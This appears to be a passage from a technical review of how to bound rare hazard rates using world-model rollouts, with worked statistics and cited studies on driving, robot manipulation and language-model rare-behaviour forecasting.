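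The qualifier "like these" is important because the crashes were imminent, the paths may have revealed that they were coming, and the uneventful clips included no near misses. If near misses replaced the uneventful clips, the neutral model might show a collision half the time, and the ratio for a clean rollout would fall to 0.5/0.14, or 3.6.

The ratios also apply only to whether a particular scene will end in a crash, not to the claim that a manoeuvre causes a crash once in 1,000 attempts. For that claim, one clean rollout from even a perfect model gives a ratio of only 1/0.999, and reaching a ratio of 10 takes about 2,300 clean rollouts.

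A second driving study, *Jev with Foresight (2026)*, found larger ratios. It tests a world model that predicts the time to collision among vehicles replayed from recordings of real traffic. The model detected 93 per cent of dangerous actions and raised false alarms for 10 per cent of safe ones. The absence of an alarm is therefore evidence of safety, since it is about 13 times as likely for a safe action as for a dangerous one (0.90/0.07).

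However, a simple rule that assumes every vehicle keeps its present velocity detected about as many dangerous actions as the learned model, with false alarms for 17 per cent of safe ones. The rule is about 12 times as likely to raise no alarm for a safe action as for a dangerous one (0.83/0.07). In this test, it therefore provided most of the evidence of safety that a clean prediction from the learned model did. The learned model's main advantage was in its alarms, which were about 9 times as likely for a dangerous action as for a safe one, compared with 5.5 times for the simple rule.

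Real evidence can also be too weak to act on. Kaur calculates how strong it must be from how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. Suppose driving into a collision is L times as bad as stopping for no reason. The car should then proceed only if the odds of a collision are below 1 to L. With a prior chance of 1 per cent, the odds start at 1 to 99. If L is 500, the clean rollout must lower those odds by a factor of about 5, which the neutral model's rollout does and Vista's does not. If L is 10,000, the required factor is about 101, and neither model's rollout comes close.

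### Why a simulated collision usually counts for more

Vista's clean rollouts are almost worthless as evidence of safety, yet a collision in one of its rollouts multiplies the odds of a real one by 0.09/0.02, or 4.5. The same two rates determine the strength of both kinds of evidence. If seeing a collision is evidence of danger, not seeing one must be evidence of safety, but the two can differ greatly in strength. With a 1 per cent prior, Vista shows a collision in only about 2 per cent of scenes, so each collision raises the estimate a lot. The clean rollouts must lower it by the same total amount, but that total is spread over the other 98 per cent of rollouts, so each one lowers it very little.

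Engineers should therefore investigate a collision in Vista's output, but a clean rollout should not reassure them. The factor of 4.5 is uncertain because it is based on a single false collision in 50 clips.

A clean rollout is sometimes stronger evidence than a collision. If the model has recall r and false alarm rate f, a clean rollout favours safety by a factor of (1 − f)/(1 − r), while a collision favours danger by a factor of r/f. The clean rollout is the stronger evidence when r is greater than 1 − f, meaning that the share of real hazards the model catches is larger than the share of safe scenes it leaves clean. The model in *Jev with Foresight* narrowly meets this condition, since it catches 93 per cent of dangerous actions and raises no alarm for 90 per cent of safe ones. The neutral model, with 86 and 92 per cent, does not meet it.

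Steering a search towards failures can make a clean result stronger evidence of safety and a failure weaker evidence of danger, because it changes the search's detection and false alarm rates. In the robot tests by Seo and colleagues, steering reproduced 94 per cent of recorded failures, but its false alarm rate is unknown. Suppose it turned half of the truly safe movements into simulated failures. A clean result would then be about 8 times as likely for a safe movement as for a dangerous one (0.5/0.06), while a failure would be only about 1.9 times as likely for a dangerous movement as for a safe one (0.94/0.5).

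Kaur finds a similar change of order when testers ask how common a harm is. Suppose a language model answers 520 test prompts without harm. This result is about 14 times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5 per cent as at 1 per cent, but only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent. A clean test is therefore good evidence against harms common enough that the test would probably have shown them. Similarly, in the crash scenes, a clean rollout from the neutral model is good evidence against a crash, because that model nearly always shows a crash that is about to happen.

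### Why more clean rollouts stop helping

Suppose one clean rollout from Vista has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.91. If Vista has the same chance of showing every hazard, a hundred clean rollouts have a combined ratio of (0.98/0.91)^100, or about 1,650. But Vista may show some hazards readily and be unable to show others, and then the ratios can't simply be multiplied.

Let s be the share of real hazards that the model can represent, and let q be the chance that one rollout shows a hazard of this kind. Given a real hazard, the probability that k rollouts are all clean is

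(1 − s) + s(1 − q)^k.

The first term covers hazards the model can never show, and extra rollouts do not reduce it. If the model raises no false alarms, k clean rollouts are certain in a safe scene, so the likelihood ratio is

1 / [(1 − s) + s(1 − q)^k].

As k grows, the ratio approaches 1/(1 − s) but never exceeds it. False alarms that are equally likely in every scene make long clean runs rarer, but they do not raise this limit.

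The accident study generated one rollout per scene, so it measured only the product of s and q. The table shows four combinations of s and q that all give Vista's recall of 9 per cent, assuming no false alarms.

| Share of hazards the model can show (s) | Chance per rollout (q) | 1 clean rollout | 10 clean | 50 clean | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 18% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
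| 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 100% | 9% | 1.1 | 2.6 | 112 | none |

Fifty clean rollouts are a hundred times stronger evidence in the last row than in the first. An analyst who multiplies the ratios is assuming the case in the last row, perhaps without realising it. A ratio of 1,000 is justified only if the share s is at least 99.9 per cent. Confirming this by the rule of three would take about 3,000 real hazards, all of which the model can show. Engineers can estimate s with less effort if they accept less certainty.

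The value of s depends on which hazards the analyst is considering. It might be high for rear-end collisions and zero for a load falling off a truck, in which case Vista's average over 100 dashcam crashes would be wrong for both. For a single specific hazard, s is the probability that the model can produce it, and the same limit applies.

Survey statisticians have long had an approximate correction for a related problem, which Kaur applies to groups of test prompts built from the same template. If each group has m members and ρ is the correlation within a group, then n trials carry about as much information as

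n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Rollouts of one scene resemble a single large group, because all of them depend on whether the model can show that scene's hazard. With a correlation of 0.1, 25 rollouts are worth about seven independent trials, and 1,000 are worth only about ten. To learn about a model's reliability, it is therefore better to run a few rollouts in each of many scenes than many rollouts in one.

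A theorem in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets another limit. The paper studies agents that must choose between computer programs without running them. Some of these agents first predict what a run would produce. They compute this prediction from the task and the code, so it cannot support a better choice than the best one the task and the code already allow, however many rollouts the agent generates.

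A driving rollout is similar. The model computes it from the camera image, the planned path, parameters fitted to old logs, and random numbers unrelated to the road. Someone who could work out everything the image and the logs imply about the next few seconds would learn nothing new from the rollout. Nobody can, so rollouts are still useful for working out some of those implications.

The theorem matters in practice for the calculation that began with a 1 per cent chance of a collision. Suppose an engineer chose that figure after seeing no other vehicle nearby in the same camera image. The model's rollout may be clean because of the same empty road. Dividing the odds by the full 6.6 would then count the empty road as evidence twice.

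### From the model rate to the real rate

Likelihood ratios compare two hypotheses about a scene. To obtain a limit on the real rate itself, we need to know how far the model's distribution can be from the real one. The usual measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event:

TV = max over events A of |P_real(A) − P_model(A)|.

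The hazard is one such event, and therefore

real rate ≤ model rate + TV.

If N independent rollouts are all clean, the rule of three puts the hazard's rate in the simulator below about 3/N, with 95 per cent confidence. The real rate can exceed the simulated rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the simulated and real distributions, so the limit on the real rate is 3/N + TV. If TV is 0.01, 300 clean rollouts give a limit of 2 per cent and a million give a limit of just over 1 per cent, because extra rollouts reduce only the 3/N term.

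The distance can grow with the length of the rollout. Suppose that, from any state, the model's distribution for the next step lies within ε of the real one. Lee and colleagues, in their work on programming agents, show that the error in a predicted probability after H steps is at most

min(1, H · ε).

With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, the model rate could be wrong by 10 percentage points. To guarantee an error below 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps, ε would have to be one in a million. These are worst cases, and the errors in a rollout may partly cancel, but a safety argument that relied on that would need evidence for it.

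In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) use a less demanding version of this bound. They had an AI agent manage two workers assembling desk lamps in Cairo, then built a simulation in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. Their bound adds up the average error at each step in the situations the agent actually reaches, instead of using the worst error anywhere. A simulator may therefore be badly wrong about streets that nobody visits without affecting the result.

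Averaging suits their purpose of predicting how many lamps the agent delivers, but it is less helpful for a rare hazard. A situation that arises on one trip in 10,000 adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the average error, yet it may cause most of the crashes.

Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the errors at each step, so their bound gives no figure for their own simulator. They distinguish three sources of error. The language model may depart from the facts it was given, which audits can detect. The facts may be poorly estimated, which more observations can slowly correct. For example, technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, and estimating the true rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 65 cases. The third source is situations that the workers never encountered. Only observing more of the city reduces this error, and none of the paper's checks measures it.

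The distance is also hard to measure for video. Even if every vehicle moves correctly, pixel differences between generated and real footage, such as in the texture of the asphalt, can bring the distance close to 1, where the bound still holds but is useless. Describing each clip only by the positions and speeds of the road users makes the distance smaller. The coarsest description records only whether a collision occurred, and the distance is then the gap between the real and model collision rates, which is what the engineer was trying to limit.

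Tests that compare real and generated clips do not solve this problem, because they provide lower limits on the distance and a safety claim requires an upper limit. If a classifier correctly identifies 75 per cent of clips from an equal mixture of both, the distance must be at least 0.5. If it does no better than guessing, the distance may be small, or the classifier may have missed the difference.

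### A hidden hazard of 1 in 10,000

Even a very small distance can allow a large relative error. In the earlier example of a standard normal variable exceeding 4, importance sampling measured a model rate of 3.17 in 100,000 to within 10 per cent.

Now suppose the real world matches this model exactly, except that in 1 case in 10,000 something else causes the hazard, such as a part breaking that the model treats as unbreakable. The total variation distance is only 0.0001. By nearly any measure of overall accuracy the model is superb. But the real rate is

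3.17 in 100,000 + 10 in 100,000 = 13.2 in 100,000,

about four times the model rate. The error bar from the importance sampling is still 10 per cent, because it describes how precisely the analyst has measured the model.

Real data can reveal the added hazard, but it takes a lot of them. The chance that 10,000 real samples contain no instance of it is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

About 30,000 samples are needed to reduce the chance of seeing no hazard to 5 per cent. Even a recorded hazard may not show that the model left something out. One case is enough to prove it if the record shows a broken part, but a case where the variable merely exceeded 4 is unremarkable, because a correct model would produce at least one in 27 per cent of such datasets.

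The example assumes that the flaw adds danger. A model could also contain a hazard that does not exist, which would make its rate too high. For recorded driving, a missing hazard is the more likely error because the logs have survivorship bias.

### An assumption that would be enough

Kaur points out that clean samples from one distribution place no limit on the rate of harm under another, unless some assumption links the two. Total variation distance is one such link, but it adds a fixed amount to the limit that no number of rollouts can remove. A bound on the ratio between the two distributions would be stronger. Suppose that for every possible future x,

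P_real(x) ≤ C · P_model(x).

Adding this up over all the futures that contain the hazard gives

real rate ≤ C · model rate.

Each additional clean rollout now lowers the upper limit on the real rate, 3C/N. When C is 10, for example, 30,000 clean rollouts limit the real rate to 1 in 1,000. The model's probabilities can all be wrong by a factor of ten and still support a useful conclusion, as long as the model never underestimates a real possibility by much more than that. Ahmed and Khalil mention a related condition from reinforcement learning, concentrability, which requires recorded data to cover the situations a new policy would reach.

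The assumption rules out the problem that limits repeated rollouts. In a scene where a crash is certain, the real rate is 1, so the model must show the crash with probability at least 1/C. If Vista had a 9 per cent chance of showing the crash in every such scene, C could be as low as about 11. If there is even one real crash that Vista can never show, no finite C works. A bounded ratio therefore requires s to be 100 per cent and sets a minimum for q.

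The ratio can also grow along a rollout. If each step's real probability is at most 1.1 times the model's, the ratio after 50 steps can reach 1.1^50, or about 117. C can be far larger in the example with the hidden hazard. If the broken part produces values above 8, which have a probability of about 6 in 10^16 under the model, C must be at least 160 billion. A bound for the hazard as a whole would need a C of only about 4, but nobody could justify that figure without knowing the real rate.

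Real data can refute the assumption if they contain an event to which the model gives almost no probability. They cannot confirm it for every event, because a hazard that the model omits and that has a rate of 1/n has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in n real samples. If no omitted hazard appears in n samples, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the combined rate of such hazards is below about 3/n. But the rule of three gives the same limit for any hazard absent from the n real samples, without using a model.

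To go further, an analyst needs to know something about how the hazard arises. Suppose a crash requires a car's vision system to misclassify an object in five frames in a row, with a 1 in 10 chance each time. The combined rate is 1 in 100,000, and estimating it to within 10 per cent by counting takes about 10 million independent attempts. But if each frame's error depends only on whether the previous frame was wrong, the analyst can estimate the chance of another error from about 900 frames that follow an error. Collecting those takes only about 9,000 frames in total, so the model's figure for each frame is easy to test.

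But if errors become more likely after several in a row, the analyst needs about 900 cases that follow four consecutive errors. Collecting them would take about 9 million attempts, almost as many as counting crashes directly. The simpler method needs fewer attempts because it assumes that earlier frames do not affect later errors, but 9,000 ordinary frames would contain only about one run of four errors to test that assumption.

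## What other measurements make rollouts informative about the tail?

Ordinary rollouts and logs reveal little about a hazard that both leave out. An analyst can add four kinds of evidence: recorded hazards, real trials matched with simulated ones, near misses, and a count of event types seen only once. Each depends on an assumption that is usually weakest for the rarest hazards.

### Known hazards as controls

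Software engineers sometimes plant bugs in a program to find out how thorough their testers are, a practice called fault seeding. Suppose the testers find 40 of 50 planted bugs, along with 20 bugs that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the testers have found about 80 per cent of each. So the program had about 25 bugs of its own, and about five are still undiscovered.

Recorded crashes can play the part of the planted bugs. An analyst who knows a model's recall and false alarm rate can use them to correct a count of simulated collisions. If the model has recall r and false alarm rate f, and a share g of its rollouts show a collision, the estimated share of scenes that really end in one is

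(g − f) / (r − f).

Suppose the neutral model from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* shows collisions in 100 of 1,000 new scenes like those in its test. With its recall of 86 per cent and false alarm rate of 8 per cent, the estimated collision rate is (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.86 − 0.08), or 2.6 per cent. But this estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate, which is uncertain. If the false alarm rate were actually 3 per cent, the estimate would be 8.4 per cent, and if it were 10 per cent, the estimate would be zero. Vista's recall is only 7 percentage points above its false alarm rate, so an error of one point in the share of scenes where it shows a collision shifts the estimate by 14 points.

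Fault seeding fails when the planted bugs are easier to find than the natural ones, and recorded hazards have the same weakness. Drivers probably share dashcam footage mostly when the crash is plainly visible, so a model's recall may be higher on this footage than on crashes that begin out of view. Recall also applies only to the kinds of hazard tested. The 86 per cent, for example, does not cover crashes between two other vehicles. If a model shows the hazard in all 30 recorded examples of one kind, the rule of three puts its miss rate for that kind below about 10 per cent. Each other kind needs its own examples, so this method cannot measure recall for hazards that nobody has recorded.

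Engineers can also add a hazard to a safe recording. The Wisconsin researchers took 158 routine scenes and used STRIVE, the search method described earlier, to put a vehicle or pedestrian on a collision course. They then gave boxes marking that movement to the neutral model. In the generated videos, vehicles moved sideways 96 per cent as far as prescribed, and pedestrians 84 per cent. The pedestrians' shortfall, about a sixth, could turn an intended collision into a near miss. This test is also easier for the model than a recorded crash, because the boxes supply the dangerous movement and the model only has to draw it.

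### Real trials paired with simulated ones

If engineers can repeat some simulated runs in the real world, they can measure the simulator's average error and subtract it. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Let Yᵢ be the outcome of real trial i (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and fᵢ the simulated outcome for the same set-up. With n paired trials and N further simulations, the estimated real failure rate is

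(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ,

where the first sum covers the paired trials and the second covers all the simulations. For example, suppose a robot fails in 4 per cent of 1,000 simulations. In 100 set-ups tried both ways, it fails seven times in reality and five times in simulation. The correction is 2 percentage points, and the estimate is 6 per cent. The simulator may be biased, provided that the paired set-ups are a random sample of the conditions of interest.

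In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects. One of their control policies had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate. They tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success. They also built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and ran the same task in a physics-based simulator.

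With 60 objects tested in both real trials and simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide. The real trials alone gave a width of 0.187. With simulation, reaching the narrower width took about a quarter fewer real trials than it would have without. For a second policy, which had trained on several objects, the reduction was about a fifth.

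The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. More simulations reduce the error in the second sum but not in the first, which depends on the variance of Yᵢ − fᵢ. If real and simulated outcomes both have variance σ² and correlation ρ, that variance is 2(1 − ρ)σ², which is smaller than σ² only if ρ exceeds 0.5. The correlation was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When Badithela and colleagues restricted the second policy to three easier starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and the simulations no longer helped.

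The sampling assumption held only roughly in these experiments. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the extra simulations used objects from a separate digital library. If those objects are easier or harder to grasp than the real ones, the correction does not remove the difference.

A model can also predict averages accurately and still miss the tail. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests a video world model on six robot policies, each in the same 90 sessions, and reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. The model evidently ranks these policies well, but a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions changes a success rate by only 0.1 percentage points and has a 58 per cent chance of never occurring in the 540 sessions.

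### Why the limit stays near 3/n

Suppose none of 60 paired trials fails, in reality or in simulation. The correction is then zero, and the estimate equals the simulated failure rate, which might be 1 in 10,000. The real rate could still be higher, because 60 trials could easily miss a failure that the simulator cannot show.

No cleverer calculation avoids the problem. Suppose a procedure always puts the real failure rate below some limit after n clean real trials. If the real rate is slightly above that limit and the simulator cannot show the failure, the simulations look exactly as they would in a safe world. When the limit is less than about 3/n, the real trials have more than a 5 per cent chance of all being clean, so the procedure is wrong too often for 95 per cent confidence. With 60 clean trials, the lowest limit the procedure can support at that confidence is 4.9 per cent, whether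 the engineers run 700 simulations or 50,000.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, state the general form of this limit for k failures in M trials. It is the largest rate e that satisfies

Σ C(M, j) · e^j · (1 − e)^(M − j) ≥ β,

where j runs from 0 to k, C(M, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of M, and 1 − β is the confidence level. With no failures the sum is just (1 − e)^M, which leads to the rule of three. One failure in 60 trials raises the limit from 4.9 to 7.7 per cent. Anyone who wants a lower limit from the same trials has to assume something about the failures that have not happened yet.

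### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory offers such an assumption. It treats a crash as the far end of a scale on which near misses are common enough to measure. Let X be a measure of danger, and u a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the amount by which X exceeds u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

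The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rare. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls as a power of y. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, X has a maximum at σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

Suppose 1 per cent of runs pass the threshold and the scale is 1. If the shape is 0, the chance that a run exceeds the threshold by more than 5 is 0.01 · e^(−5), or 6.7 in 100,000. With a shape of 0.2, the chance is 0.01 · 2^(−5), or 31 in 100,000. The table gives the expected number of such runs in a million.

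| Shape ξ | Exceed the threshold by 2 | By 5 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 778 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1,074 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,353 | 67 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1,859 | 313 | 41 |

The four shapes' predictions differ by little more than a factor of two near the threshold, where the data lie, but one shape predicts dozens of the most extreme events and another makes them impossible. With k runs above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated shape is roughly 1/√k. Distinguishing a shape of 0 from one of 0.2 with reasonable confidence therefore takes about 100 runs above the threshold, or 10,000 runs in all.

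### Near misses at five junctions

Traffic researchers have long used this method on recorded near misses. The review *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that estimated crash risk in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from data collected by self-driving cars. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) applies the method to near misses from a learned simulator.

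They simulated five separate hours of traffic at each of five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. For each encounter they recorded the shortest time to collision, meaning the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current velocity. A crash has a time of zero. They fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to the short times and extended it to zero.

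When Liu and colleagues fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, the predicted yearly number of crashes fell within the 95 per cent interval from police records at all five junctions. A conventional rule-based simulator with default settings gave only zeros or invalid fits. The number of crashes that occurred in the learned simulator predicted real crashes very poorly. The simulator produced none at three junctions, and its counts at the other two scaled up to 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year, compared with real figures of 0.67 and 2.67.

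That failure is partly due to the short simulations, since one crash in five hours scales up to 1,752 a year. But the larger figure corresponds to 27 crashes in five hours, which is a fault in the simulator. Liu and colleagues attribute the fault to the training data, which contain many near misses but hardly any crashes. If they are right, extrapolation has an advantage here, because it uses the simulator only where the simulator had examples to learn from.

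The success at all five junctions is weaker evidence than it sounds. The police records contain only about 17 crashes in three years, so the intervals are wide, and a guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would have fallen within all five. The yearly figures are also calculated as if every hour were a weekday morning peak.

The predictions also depended a great deal on the choice of fit. When the researchers combined the five hours before fitting, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. At one junction, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, from the same simulated traffic. At another, the combined fit had a negative shape parameter that implied a minimum time to collision of about 0.2 seconds, which ruled out crashes at a junction where police had recorded two.

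### Is a near miss a crash that almost happened?

*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) states the assumption behind these extrapolations, that conflicts and collisions are extremes of the same spectrum of ordinary interactions. This seems reasonable for drivers who follow too closely, since braking slightly later turns a near miss into a crash. It is less reasonable for drivers who have fallen asleep, because most near misses involve someone who reacted, so collecting more of them reveals little about people who never do.

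A learned model can also produce near misses by mistake. In some of Vista's rollouts of real crashes, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing even though no simulated driver had acted to avoid a crash. Software would record this as a near miss. If a model does this regularly, short distances cluster just above zero, and the fitted curve may end before it reaches a crash. This could explain the fit that ruled out crashes in Leeds, or that result could be due to chance.

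An analyst can partly test the assumption by fitting the curve to mild near misses and checking whether it predicts the number of severe ones, both in simulation and in real recordings. Liu and colleagues compared whole distributions of times to collision and found that the learned simulator matched field data better than the rule-based one. This is encouraging, but most of the distribution comes from ordinary traffic rather than near misses.

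Sometimes failures have a separate cause that no trend would predict. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models many versions of school mathematics problems, with different names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, about 82 per cent of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7, while other fractions rarely caused failures. Testing only the other fractions would have given little warning.

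### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models give a cleaner test of extrapolation, because researchers can check a forecast by running many more queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), each query has a probability p of producing a specified harmful answer. This probability is informative even when no harmful answer has appeared. The researchers convert it to a score,

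ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer queries. A straight line corresponds to a shape of zero in the generalised Pareto formula.

For example, suppose that on the line, p is 1 in a million for the riskiest query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. The value of −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. It falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 6.1 at 10,000 and 4.1 at 100,000, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should produce the harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time.

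Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. Their method underestimated the probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They drew the small and large sets of queries from the same distribution and did not test what happens when users start asking different questions.

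In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) identify two ways such a forecast can fail. The tail may curve away from the line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of input that turns out to be the most dangerous. They tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, in one example by a factor of about 60.

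To fix this, they change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They forecast the worst results in the large set from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. The forecast could also become accurate because the model became more dangerous, so they use only adjustments that would lower a task's risk score.

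In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only minimised risk. For an agent crossing a grid with rare traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to perform well. The typical error, which scales with the square root, shrank by a factor of roughly 8 in the game and 4 on the grid. Worst-case risk fell about as much as under direct risk minimisation, or more.

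A similar approach might suit a driving policy. If a car's clearance from pedestrians shrinks steadily as scenes get harder, its worst scenes are easier to forecast than if it keeps two metres away until it fails to see someone. But training can change only the car's part of the risk, not the pedestrians'. It also needs a training set that contains the rare kinds of scene, so it can't be done for a hazard missing from every log.

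### Event types seen only once

All three kinds of evidence so far concern hazards that someone has named. A fourth method estimates how often an entirely new type of event will turn up. Estimating each type's probability by its share of the logs leaves nothing for types that have not appeared, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability of those types the missing mass. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

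f₁ / n,

where n is the number of logs and f₁ is the number of event types that appear exactly once. If 12 types each appear once in 10,000 logs, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. About one new log in 830 should then contain a type of event that none of the earlier logs contained.

The reasoning is simple if each log contains one type of event. A log is a surprise if its type appears in none of the others, meaning that type occurs only once in the whole collection. Checking each of the 10,000 logs against the rest gives 12 surprises, so the estimated chance that the next log will be a surprise is 0.12%. The standard error is at least √12/10,000, or about 0.035 percentage points.

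*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI agents, whose new types of failure might include leaking a password or deleting a database. A developer who checks the estimate after every test and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop too early. The paper's method gives an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding sessions, this limit was tighter than those based directly on the Good-Turing estimate.

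How much of the probability lies in types with too little data depends on what counts as a type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. The recordings contain 14 types when sorted by activity, such as walking. Adding the sensor's tilt makes 44, and adding the intensity of movement makes 78. Finer types have fewer examples each, so more of the probability lies in types with too little data. For driving, "pedestrian in the road" may have thousands of examples while "pedestrian in the road chasing a dog at night" has one. Li and colleagues suggest a practical definition for failures, in which a failure is new if no existing fix would have prevented it.

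Good-Turing also assumes that the logs are independent draws from the conditions in which the system will operate. If one lorry's spilled load appears in two consecutive clips, it counts as a type seen twice and drops out of f₁, which makes the estimate too low. Counting whole journeys instead of clips avoids this, but logs from careful drivers in good weather still cannot show how often a car will meet new types of event in winter.

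For the same reason, applying the method only to rollouts estimates the chance that the next rollout will show something new, not the chance that real roads will. A world model with a narrow range may soon stop producing anything new. Suppose a model can generate only 20 types of event, each reasonably often. After 10,000 rollouts, every type has appeared many times, so f₁ and the estimated missing mass are both zero. Real logs from the same roads might still contain 12 types that appeared only once.

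Those 12 logs are also useful as controls. An engineer can keep them out of the training data, start the world model shortly before each event, and count how many of the events it generates. If it generates none, it probably handles other rare types badly too, although 12 cases allow only a rough estimate. The Good-Turing figure does not separate harmless surprises from dangerous ones, so the unseen 0.12 per cent could be unusual parades or bridge collapses.

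## What happens when planners, human overseers and regulators rely on rollouts?

A hazard missing from a rollout does the most harm when a decision depends on that rollout. A planner may choose a plan because its predicted future looks good, and a human overseer may approve it for the same reason. A regulator may then accept simulated results as part of the case for allowing the system on the road.

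### The optimiser's curse

A planner with a world model simulates a future for each candidate plan, scores the futures and carries out the plan with the best score. Every score contains some error, and the plan with the best score tends to be one that was scored too highly. The chosen plan therefore usually turns out worse than predicted, even if the scores are right on average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Wang and colleagues also warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a world model predicts too optimistically.

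The curse gets worse as the search covers more plans. If ten plans are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest score exceeds the plan's true value by an average of 1.5 standard deviations of that error. With 1,000 plans, the average excess is 3.2 standard deviations.

Leaving a rare hazard out of a single rollout can decide which plan a planner chooses. For example, a car behind a stopped van can either wait or pull out fast. Waiting scores 0.8. Pulling out scores 0.95 if the rollout is clean and 0 if it shows a collision, and in this scene pulling out does end in a collision. A planner that draws one rollout per plan will pull out whenever the model fails to show the collision. At Vista's recall of 9 per cent in the dashcam tests, it makes the dangerous choice 91 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent at the neutral model's recall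 of 86 per cent.

Now give the planner ten ways of pulling out, all of which end in a collision. If the neutral model misses each collision independently, the chance that at least one of the ten looks clean is

1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78 per cent,

and the planner will choose a plan that looks clean. The misses may instead come together, in which case the figure could stay near 14 per cent. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot whose internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle. The model then predicts a clear path, and would presumably do so for every plan that crosses that spot.

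The planner could draw five rollouts per plan and judge each plan by the worst. If misses are independent, the neutral model would overlook a given collision about once in 19,000 cases, while Vista would still overlook it 62 per cent of the time. But the neutral model also showed false collisions in 8 per cent of uneventful dashcam clips. At that rate, five independent rollouts would lead the planner to reject a safe plan about a third of the time. Drawing more rollouts also doesn't help if the model cannot represent the hazard at all, because none of them will show it.

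### Correcting the model while the robot moves

After a robot acts, software can compare what its cameras recorded with the prediction. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) builds this comparison into a safety filter, a program that checks each action the robot's ordinary control policy proposes and switches to a backup policy if the action looks dangerous.

The filter relies on a safety value, V. Roughly, V is the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it behaves as safely as it can, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. A network learns V from rollouts inside the world model, using the rule

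V(z_t) = (1 − γ) · l(z_t) + γ · min{ l(z_t), max_a V(ẑ_{t+1}) },

where z_t is the internal state, l(z_t) is the present safety margin, ẑ_{t+1} is the state the model predicts after action a, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The optimiser's curse can enter through the maximum over actions. If the model wrongly predicts that some last-moment swerve will save the robot, the maximum selects that swerve, and the filter waits too long.

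Cao and Bansal leave V as it is and change how the filter uses it:

1. The filter infers the actual state from the latest images and measures its distance from the predicted state, ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖.
2. From the errors so far, it sets a radius that it expects about one error in five to exceed. Errors above the radius tend to enlarge it, and errors below let it shrink, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It searches the states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest V, and judges the proposed action by that state.

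The filter therefore relies more on a model that has been accurate so far than on one that has just been wrong. At the start, when there are few error measurements to go on, it uses the maximum radius.

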